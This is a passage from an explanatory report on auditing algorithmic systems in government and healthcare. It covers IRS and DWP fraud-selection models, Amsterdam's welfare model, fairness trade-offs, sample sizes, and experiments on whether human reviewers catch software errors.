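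These arrangements suit prediction tools because the auditor mainly needs totals. To audit notes, someone has to read or listen to individual cases. The auditor could choose a random sample for clinicians to judge inside the hospital. These clinicians would need permission to see the records, and preferably wouldn't be the ones who wrote the notes. Secure systems also often withhold very small counts to protect patients' identities, which can hide a serious error that affected only three people.

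### Disclosure rules in the US, UK and EU

Since January 2025, health record software with US federal certification has had to give its users 31 facts about each prediction tool it offers, including who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed in tests and how the developer would monitor it. Developers have also had to manage the tools' risks. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, is reducing its requirements under its October 2026 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Both duties end on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

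The office argued for removing the disclosure requirement on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the medical-device regulator and a federal anti-discrimination rule were responsible for the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public comments on the requirement opposed removing it. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers of the information were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. This objection is strong, especially because many of these tools fall outside the device regulator's review. Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts. But these are developers' claims, which an auditor needs to test, because performance figures can be as misleading as those in Epic's information sheet for its first sepsis model.

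According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England told health organisations in April 2025 to use only note-writing tools that had been through a safety assessment and were on the medicines regulator's register as Class I medical devices. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and manufacturers declare their own compliance for most products in it. An auditor can therefore use the registration to identify the responsible company and ask for its safety documents, but registration doesn't provide an independent error rate.

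The EU has no separate regime for these tools, and how they are regulated depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer declares. Software that only transcribes or stores a conversation is normally not a medical device. Software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a higher device class that an outside body must assess, and the AI Act then treats it as high-risk. The Act's duties for such devices had not yet taken effect in December 2026. A supplier can avoid much of this scrutiny by describing its product as an administrative aid, so an auditor should compare the description with the notes the product writes. In Ontario's tests, some scribes added blood tests and referrals that nobody had mentioned.

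## Auditing systems that select people for tax and benefit checks

If a model picks the people a tax office investigates, it also determines most of the evidence about its own accuracy, because the office learns the truth only about those people. A hospital, by contrast, eventually learns which of its patients developed sepsis, including most of those who never triggered an alert.

Suppose a model rates every florist as low-risk. Nobody investigates them, so the office's files show no dishonest florists, however many there are. An auditor can use those files to calculate the model's precision, which is the share of flagged people who turn out to have something wrong, but not how many cases the model missed. If the office trains its next model on the same files, that model will also learn to rate florists as low-risk.

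Even when someone is investigated, the recorded result may be wrong. The IRS conducts most examinations of the earned income tax credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, by post. If a taxpayer doesn't reply by the deadline, the agency generally disallows the claim and counts the examination as productive. The taxpayer may have cheated, moved house or misunderstood the letter. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* recommended that the IRS also calculate its no-change rate without the cases where taxpayers didn't reply. According to Accounting Today's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*, GAO was concerned that an agency that uses past results to plan examinations could end up selecting people who tend not to reply instead of people who broke the rules.

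### Investigating some people at random

The remedy is to investigate a random share of cases, whatever their scores. The IRS has long done this through its National Research Program, which covered roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year between 2010 and 2014, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Examiners go through these returns almost line by line. The program accounted for about 2 percent of the returns the IRS examined for 2014.

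Random checks cost money and intrude on people who gave no cause for suspicion. In an invented example, an agency can carry out 10,000 investigations a year. It finds a problem in 30 percent of the cases its model picks but only 5 percent of random ones. If it sets aside 500 investigations for random cases, they will uncover about 25 problems instead of 150. If each problem is worth £2,000, the agency loses £250,000. It also investigates 475 blameless people instead of 350. In return, it learns that about 3 to 7 percent of all cases have a problem, which lets it estimate how many the model misses.

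The burden of a check varies a lot from person to person. Amsterdam's welfare investigators can ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. In the US, an examination can freeze a refund that a poor family was counting on. An agency could treat people it selects at random more gently, for example by paying the money while it checks. But if it also asks these people fewer questions, it will find fewer problems among them, which makes the model look better by comparison.

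The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff review the requests that the model rates as high-risk, together with a random sample that includes low-risk ones. For high-risk requests that staff approve, the typical delay is one day.

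DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as the random sample. It describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that it takes the same fraction of each kind, so that the sample represents all requests. The phrase can't mean half of each, because the ratio then couldn't exceed two, even if the low-risk requests contained no fraud.

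A ratio of 2.9 could also mean that 58 percent of flagged requests are fraudulent compared with 20 percent of all requests, or 2.9 percent compared with 1 percent. In the second case, almost everyone the model flags is innocent. DWP's assessment doesn't give either rate. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) quotes the department's top official, Peter Schofield, telling a parliamentary committee that "we do not have a formal random enquiry programme" to measure the share of requests that are fraudulent. An auditor should ask how large the existing random sample is, and why it can't provide at least a rough estimate.

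### Using examination results at the IRS

TIGTA's May 2025 audit found that the IRS selection models did not always incorporate examination results. The newer models flag unusual entries and learn from current tax returns rather than past examinations. This keeps them from reproducing the habits of earlier examiners, but they can flag honest taxpayers whose returns are unusual.

TIGTA suggested a simple check on the model that recommends three issues for each individual return. The IRS could use data it already had to count how often each recommended issue led to a change in the tax bill, and to identify which issues examiners had added themselves and found productive. Timing was one obstacle, because the first examinations of 2021 returns began in October 2022 and few had finished when the model made its last run in February 2023. Corporate examinations took more than a year on average.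 But late results can still improve the next year's model.

The IRS agreed to use examination results and to create a plan to measure performance, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. A federal database of inspectors' reports lists all three of TIGTA's recommendations as open.

Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights* objected that past IRS examinations aren't neutral, so a model that learns from them could repeat their bias. This is a good argument against training a model only on cases that earlier models or officials selected, but a much weaker one against using those cases to check the current model's suggestions. The IRS can use its random examinations for training and for estimating what the model misses, and its 1969 scoring formula already depends on them.

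The IRS has also been piloting AI to choose the research sample. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the agency had not finished documenting several elements of the models. Documentation matters because a research sample can give returns different chances of selection, but statisticians can correct for the differences only if they know what the chances were.

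### Racial disparity in US tax examinations

In January 2023, Elzayn and colleagues, who included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, first circulated their study of whether the IRS examined Black taxpayers more often than others. They had data on 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 examinations, but the IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race.

The researchers therefore estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from three facts: first name, surname and neighbourhood, meaning a census area of usually 600 to 3,000 people. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname is three times as common, and a Black person is four times as likely as anyone else to live in that neighbourhood. About 12 percent of Americans are Black, so the odds before looking at these facts are 12 to 88. Multiplying gives

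(12/88) × 2 × 3 × 4 ≈ 3.3,

or odds of 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 77 percent.

This calculation assumes that the three facts are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records and compared the estimated probabilities with the race people had stated there. The estimates were roughly right.

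They then calculated the gap in two ways. The first method counts the taxpayer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups and makes the gap look smaller. The second method fits a straight line relating the probability of being Black to the chance of an examination, and compares the two ends of the line. It exaggerates the gap if people with distinctively Black names or neighbourhoods are examined more often for other reasons, such as lower incomes. In the North Carolina data, the first method underestimated the gap and the second overestimated it, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates.

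The IRS examined Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, at a time when the IRS examined 0.54 percent of all returns.

The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* attributes only about 14 percent of the gap in the study to Black taxpayers being more likely to claim the EITC, which attracts many examinations. Most of the rest arose among people who claimed the credit, where the examination rate for Black claimants was 2.9 to 4.4 times that for others. This was not simply because Black claimants owed more, since they had a higher examination rate in every group when the researchers sorted claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported.

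### How the choice of target produced the gap

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues built their own selection models and tested them on 71,878 random examinations from 2010 to 2014. Without the random examinations, they would have known the true tax bill only for people the IRS already suspected.

A model built to find overclaimed credits, the publicly stated aim of the main IRS programme for EITC claims, selected Black claimants more often than others. A model built to find the largest total amount of unpaid tax selected them less often. The largest amounts came from people who had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and who were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on which children a taxpayer can claim. As with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness, much of the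 harm came from the choice of what to predict.

The IRS had reasons to target the EITC. About a quarter of EITC spending goes out in improper payments, and checking whether a child lives with a taxpayer costs less than going through business accounts. The heavy scrutiny dates from a 1997 political deal to preserve the credit's funding. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) shows how it affects the poor. The paper found a spike in the 2014 examination rate, to about 1.2 percent, among people with almost no income. The rate fell to about 0.7 percent when examinations about eligibility for the credit were left out.

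Switching to selection by total unpaid tax would find more unpaid tax from the same number of examinations, but each examination would cost more. This weakens the defence that racial disparity was an unavoidable result of efficient enforcement, although an agency with a fixed budget might have to do fewer examinations.

The target doesn't explain the whole gap, which was larger than the differences in overclaimed credits would justify. Elzayn and colleagues suspected that the data on family relationships were less informative for Black taxpayers, but they could not confirm this for the IRS's own model, whose details are confidential. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) offers some support for their suspicion. The IRS told TIGTA that parents' social security numbers were often missing from its data, particularly for Black and Hispanic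 fathers, which made it harder to confirm that a child was theirs.

### What the IRS did next

The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. It introduced a new scoring model for EITC returns in 2024 and planned two pilots of machine-learning models, one of which looks at business expenses. It also cut new EITC examinations by 53 percent, from 183,607 in the 2023 fiscal year to 86,521 in 2024.

Fewer examinations mean fewer innocent people of any race go through one. But cutting the number of examinations would not alone make selection more even. If the examination rates for two groups fall from 3 and 1 percent to 1.5 and 0.5 percent, the first group's rate is still three times the second's.

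TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS planned to estimate taxpayers' race with the same name-and-address method once most of the examinations had closed, and to compare the results with the earlier gap. It also agreed to monitor the demographics of selected taxpayers every year. A measurable goal would still have to specify which gap to reduce and by how much, and more than one choice is reasonable.

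### When two standards of fairness conflict

In an invented example, a model checks two groups, and real problems are twice as common in Group B as in Group A. The model spots the same share of real problems in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of blameless people in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with a real problem | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of those with a problem) | 80 | 160 |
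| Wrongly flagged (10% of those without) | 90 | 80 |
| Precision | 80 of 170, or 47% | 160 of 240, or 67% |

The error rates are the same for both groups, but flags are less reliable where real problems are rarer, as with sepsis alerts. More than half of the flagged people in Group A are blameless, compared with a third in Group B.

To raise Group A's precision to 67 percent while still catching 80 problems, the agency would have to cut the number of people wrongly flagged there from 90 to 40. Then 4.4 percent of blameless people in Group A would face an investigation, compared with 10 percent in Group B. Both standards can hold at once if the groups have the same share of real problems (the base rate) or if the model never flags a blameless person, but real systems rarely meet either condition.

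There is a good case for each standard. Someone who has done nothing wrong can object if belonging to a particular group makes them more likely to be investigated, and someone who has been flagged can object if the agency needs less evidence to flag members of their group. An auditor can measure both gaps but can't determine mathematically which matters more. Legislators, courts or elected officials have to choose the standard, preferably before anyone sees the results. The auditor should then report the other measures too, so that people can see the trade-offs.

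### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair model. The city intended its "Smart Check" to replace the first screening of welfare applications, in which staff decide which ones to investigate. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a problem. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results.

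The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which explicitly referred to gender or ethnic background. The city trained it on past investigations, more than half of which staff had labelled as worth investigating, although they normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the labels were subjective. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

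| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

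It then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants whose cases had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not. The gap in wrongful flags between these groups almost disappeared on the test data, but the gap in the second measure grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. When base rates differ, it is mathematically impossible to close both gaps completely, but a more accurate model can still narrow both. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the mathematics when it concludes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

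From June to August 2023 the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications. The earlier bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project, and *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the tool in the national register, lists it as out of use.

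The old process had also been biased, with staff more likely to wrongly investigate women than men. But the city couldn't compare the two methods during the pilot because the model had completely replaced the staff. If the city had left a random share of applications to staff, it could have found out whether the model was worse than they were or whether that summer's applicants were different.

Stopping was still sensible, and the city deserves credit for testing a live system and acting on the result. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

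### How many cases a comparison needs

Chance may explain part of Amsterdam's reversal, because three months of applications can leave few cases in each group. Before starting, an auditor should calculate how many cases each group needs.

Suppose a system wrongly flags 2 percent of one group and 3 percent of another. The auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (the "power" of the test), and accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the "significance level"). The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

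*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The required number of people rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Distinguishing 2 percent from 4 percent takes about 1,140 people per group, but distinguishing 2 percent from 2.5 percent takes about 13,800.

If one group makes up only 5 percent of applicants, a simple random sample would need 76,000 people to include 3,800 of its members. The auditor can avoid this by sampling the smaller group more heavily. Even so, a small town may not have 3,800 such applicants in a decade, and would then have to combine its data with data from other towns that use the same system.

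These numbers are often manageable for wrongful flags, because the agency investigates flagged people anyway and the auditor only needs the records. To measure missed cases, somebody would have to investigate thousands of unflagged people in each group. Elzayn and colleagues therefore combined five years of random IRS examinations.

When a sample is too small, auditors often report that they found no significant difference, which sounds reassuring. They should give the range of differences that the data can't rule out.

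### The UK's fairness analyses

DWP introduced its advances model in 2021. The charity Public Law Project obtained an internal analysis under freedom-of-information law that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A parliamentary committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. DWP then promised to publish its analysis, as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports.

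DWP's assessment, published in July 2025, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model refers each group to staff and how often those referrals are right. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | How often referred | How often the referral was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
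| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treated a result as good if both numbers were above 1 or both were below it. It admitted that the model worked less well than expected for older claimants and non-UK nationals, and promised to retrain the model. DWP nevertheless found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running, mainly because an employee makes every decision.

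Whether the model passes for non-UK nationals depends on the standard. Their referrals were right about as often as those of UK nationals, so the model roughly passes a test of equal precision. But it referred them 2.27 times as often, so they were also more than twice as likely to face a needless check, and the model fails by the measure that Amsterdam chose.

DWP's own test can also miss a problem. It classed the result for couples as good because both numbers were below 1. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 1,000 single claimants, with 40 referrals right and 60 wrong. It would then refer 83 of every 1,000 couples, with about 8 referrals right and 75 wrong. Couples would face more needless checks than single people, although the model refers them less often. Whether this happens depends on the actual success rates, which DWP should publish.

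A referral counts as right if an employee refuses the advance. DWP doesn't tell employees the risk score or that the model made the referral, which is a good safeguard against simply agreeing with the model but doesn't protect against employees' own prejudices. If employees were too quick to refuse foreign applicants, the model would appear more accurate for those applicants than it is.

The financial benefit appears small. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. DWP pays about 1.4 million advances a year and credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud.

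In April 2026 Trendall was still expecting details of the retraining in a forthcoming assessment of the model's effectiveness. DWP wrote to the parliamentary committee about that assessment in July, and the committee published the letter in September. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality. It sought assurances from DWP and closed the matter in August without further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). An assurance that a model doesn't use nationality would not settle the issue, because selection rates can still differ between groups, as they did by race at the IRS even though it never used race.

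IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP is testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review. Staff will again make all the decisions. A review can put a person's regular income at risk, so checking randomly chosen claims as controls would be more intrusive than it is for advances. Without these controls, DWP would again have little evidence about the claims its model does not select.

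### Auditing without data on ethnicity

The July 2025 assessment tested only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. DWP asks claimants about others, including ethnicity, but answering is optional, and too few of the people the model flagged had answered to meet DWP's 70 percent minimum. Amnesty International told the parliamentary committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

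DWP's caution has a statistical basis, because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But incomplete data can still give a range, as the two estimates of the American racial gap did. DWP could also commission a confidential survey of a random sample of claimants and focus on getting replies. A survey with a few thousand people in each group could detect a fairly large gap.

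European data protection law allows organisations to process data on ethnic origin only under specific exceptions, and many agencies hold no such data. Nationality is a poor substitute because a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco counts as Dutch in Amsterdam's figures. DWP also warns against using nationality to draw conclusions about any protected characteristic. Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses works fairly well for Black Americans because the US census publishes the racial make-up of small areas. France's census doesn't ask about ethnicity, so an auditor there would have much less data to work from. Auditors who use such estimates should first test them against self-reported race or ethnicity, as Elzayn and colleagues did in North Carolina.

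Auditors can also keep sensitive data away from the people who run the model. For the American study, a small group of Treasury economists matched tax records to voter records in a separate, secure environment and gave the other researchers only anonymous results. A national statistics office could do the same with census or survey answers. The benefits agency would not learn any claimant's ethnicity, and the auditor would see only the totals for each group.

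Lighthouse Reports had a looser arrangement with Amsterdam. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and gave the journalists counts of right and wrong flags for each group. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the numbers. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. An auditor with the right to watch the tests, or to rerun them inside the city's offices, would rely less on trust.

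## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Agencies often answer doubts about their software by pointing to the people who make the final decisions, as the UK's benefits department and Ontario's minister did. An auditor can test whether those people catch the software's mistakes.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A nurse may give the wrong drug because the software recommends it, or overlook a sick patient because no alarm went off. Other people show algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on software, while being accountable for their decisions made them more careful.

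Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following an AI's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 percent.

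### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) gives four conditions for effective oversight, taken from work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and the intention to do the job properly. The Supervisor, which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, adds that employers must provide time and training. An auditor can look for most of these before testing any decisions.

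| What the reviewer needs | What happens without it | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The caseworker reads the summary and skips the letter | Cases per person per day, and which documents staff opened |
| Information the machine lacks | The reviewer has no basis for disagreeing | What the screen shows, and whether staff can contact the person affected |
| Skill | The reviewer doesn't recognise a wrong answer | Results on cases with known answers |
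| Authority | A manager has to approve every change | The rules on overriding, and how many requests managers refused |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Agreeing is the safe choice | Performance targets, and the extra work each override creates |

From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category but had little authority to do so in practice. According to the Supervisor, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

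The penalty for disagreeing with a recommendation can be informal. A caseworker who overrules a correct recommendation has made her own mistake, whereas she has followed the procedure if she approves a wrong one. Targets can also discourage disagreement. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, managers wanted a high volume of debt notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

### How caseload sets the time for each case

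The time available for each case depends on three numbers:

minutes per case = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ number of cases.

In a hypothetical benefits office, 10 caseworkers each spend six hours a day on reviews, and 900 claims arrive daily. That gives them 3,600 minutes in total, or four minutes per claim. A twelve-page medical letter with 400 words on each page takes 20 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If every claim included a letter that long, the caseworkers couldn't read them all in a day, however conscientious they were. The office would need 50 caseworkers.

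It could instead divide the time unevenly. If only 90 of the claims included a long letter, the caseworkers could spend 20 minutes on each of those and still have just over two minutes for each of the others. But if software decides which claims are simple, the auditor has to check that software too.

Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). An auditor can use a heavy caseload to refute an agency's claim that its staff read everything. A light caseload doesn't prove the claim, because reviewers with plenty of time may still approve cases without looking at them.

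### Can reviewers tell good advice from bad?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a large experiment on this question. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to do sums for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay money from a lender. They then used the results to train AI models that predicted how well each person would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with facts such as age and education, and they favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

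In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. A third of the professionals worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers warned the group using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic, including gender, affected an applicant's grade.

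The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, but they followed neither closely. Even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. This weak influence was still enough to change the outcome. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair model treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic, discriminatory model favoured men.

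Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Either should worry an auditor, because reviewers improve a system only if they accept its good advice more often than its bad advice, and these professionals did not.

The payment rules may partly explain this. The professionals were paid more if the applicants they chose did well, but not for being fair. The generic models were also more accurate, at least on the data the researchers had used to build them, so the professionals had a financial reason to follow them. Real employees can face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on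 discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends giving reviewers such guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in the Netherlands and found none. They asked members of the public to judge teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

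A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but did not find this selective acceptance. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggested the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result might not last, and an auditor should compare how often reviewers correct errors against different groups instead of relying on one average.

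*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested whether people notice a blatant bias. The analysis covers 294 people, recruited online, who acted as hiring managers and chose one candidate from each of 60 pairs. For 20 of the pairs, they had recommendations from a supposed AI assistant. Fourteen of those 20 pairs consisted of a man and a woman, and the assistant always recommended the same gender. Participants followed it about 70 percent of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified. Only eight people reported noticing any systematic bias, but the question was optional, so others may have noticed and not mentioned it.

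If the assistant had been equally likely to recommend either gender, the chance of it picking the same one 14 times in a row would have been about 1 in 8,000. The pattern would have been obvious in a list of its recommendations, but the participants saw only one pair at a time. Agencies therefore need someone to check the totals for discrimination, and shouldn't expect people who review individual cases to detect it.

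### When explanations help

About half of Kuhl and Bush's participants also got explanations. For example, the assistant might write that it would have recommended the other candidate if her education had been better. This was untrue, because it chose by gender and then mentioned one of the rejected candidate's weaker scores. The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the advice.

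The explanations affected the decisions people later made without the assistant. People who had seen no explanations leaned towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned the other way. This result comes from only 130 participants, so it needs repeating, but it gives no reason to think explanations make people neutral.

Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. The Supervisor cites a 2021 experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They made significantly worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine reports another experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to ignore poor advice, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

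However, the Supervisor cites 2023 work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations can reduce overreliance, especially when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. A likely reason is that a good explanation makes the answer easier to check. If a summary of a medical letter links each statement to the page it came from, a caseworker can check a statement in seconds. If the summary only remarks that the claimant "does not meet the mobility criteria", she has to read the whole letter. An auditor can test whether an agency's explanations help by giving reviewers the same wrong outputs with and without explanations and comparing how many errors the reviewers catch.

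### When reviewers do correct the machine

The best-known example of reviewers correcting a machine comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault made the county's risk formula show staff wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares their decisions in those cases with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the formula's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval.

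The hotline staff were well placed to catch large errors in individual scores. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the formula did not use, and they could look up the family's records, so a badly wrong score would often have clashed with what they knew. They would have had much more trouble noticing a formula that slightly overstated the risk for every poor family, because no single case would have looked odd.

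Queensland's camera reviewers also reject most of what the software flags, though they may still pass many of the wrong images.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". Green reviews the evidence on how people work with algorithms and concludes that they mostly can't do what these policies require.

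He thinks the policies fail to prevent harm and also cause it. A promise of human oversight creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to introduce a faulty or controversial algorithm. When something goes wrong, the front-line employee gets the blame, although senior officials chose the system and a company built it.

Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One example is the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted her 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. She had been watching a television show. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for not making sure that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company,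 and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) take a more favourable view of making people responsible. A machine can't be liable for harm, so a human overseer gives the victim someone to hold to account. A person can also consider circumstances missing from the software's data, as when a teacher learns that a failing student has been caring for younger siblings. But it is unfair to hold an employee responsible for a check she had no time or authority to carry out. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may lack time or knowledge, and criticise the EU AI Act's oversight duty for neglecting the organisations that employ them.

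The other reply to Green is that agencies can design oversight better and test whether it works. The article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended randomised trials of oversight before a high-risk system is approved. Under its proposal, nobody should use the system in that form if reviewers couldn't correct its biases.

Green accepts that some improvement is possible. He wants an agency to present evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. So he and the defenders of oversight agree that an untested reviewer shouldn't count as a safeguard. They disagree about how often reviewers would pass the test, and the rate probably differs greatly between judging a photograph and judging a disability claim. Green is also right that a good result would not justify every system, because even reviewers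 who catch every error can't make an unlawful system lawful.

### Override rates, time and second reviews

The Supervisor recommends regular outside audits of the people as well as the software, and calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. The easiest measure for agencies to supply is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. An outside audit of VioGén, the Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. How worrying that is depends on how often the system is wrong.

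The table compares two invented offices with the same override rate. Each recommendation is simply to approve or refuse a claim.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 50 | 20 |
| Overrides that replaced a right answer with a wrong one | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 210 |

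An auditor needs to know which overrides were right, because the override rate doesn't show whether reviewers reduce errors. Two offices could both have an override rate of 5 percent, even if reviewers in the first catch every error without adding any and reviewers in the second add more errors than they correct.

Logs of the time spent on each case are more informative, especially when the times are very short. If a claim includes a twelve-page letter, a reviewer who approves it after eight seconds has not read the letter. An experienced reviewer may need very little time for an easy case, however. The auditor can count the very fast approvals and check whether they become more common late in the day or when a backlog builds up. Long times are harder to interpret because a file may stay open while the reviewer does something else.

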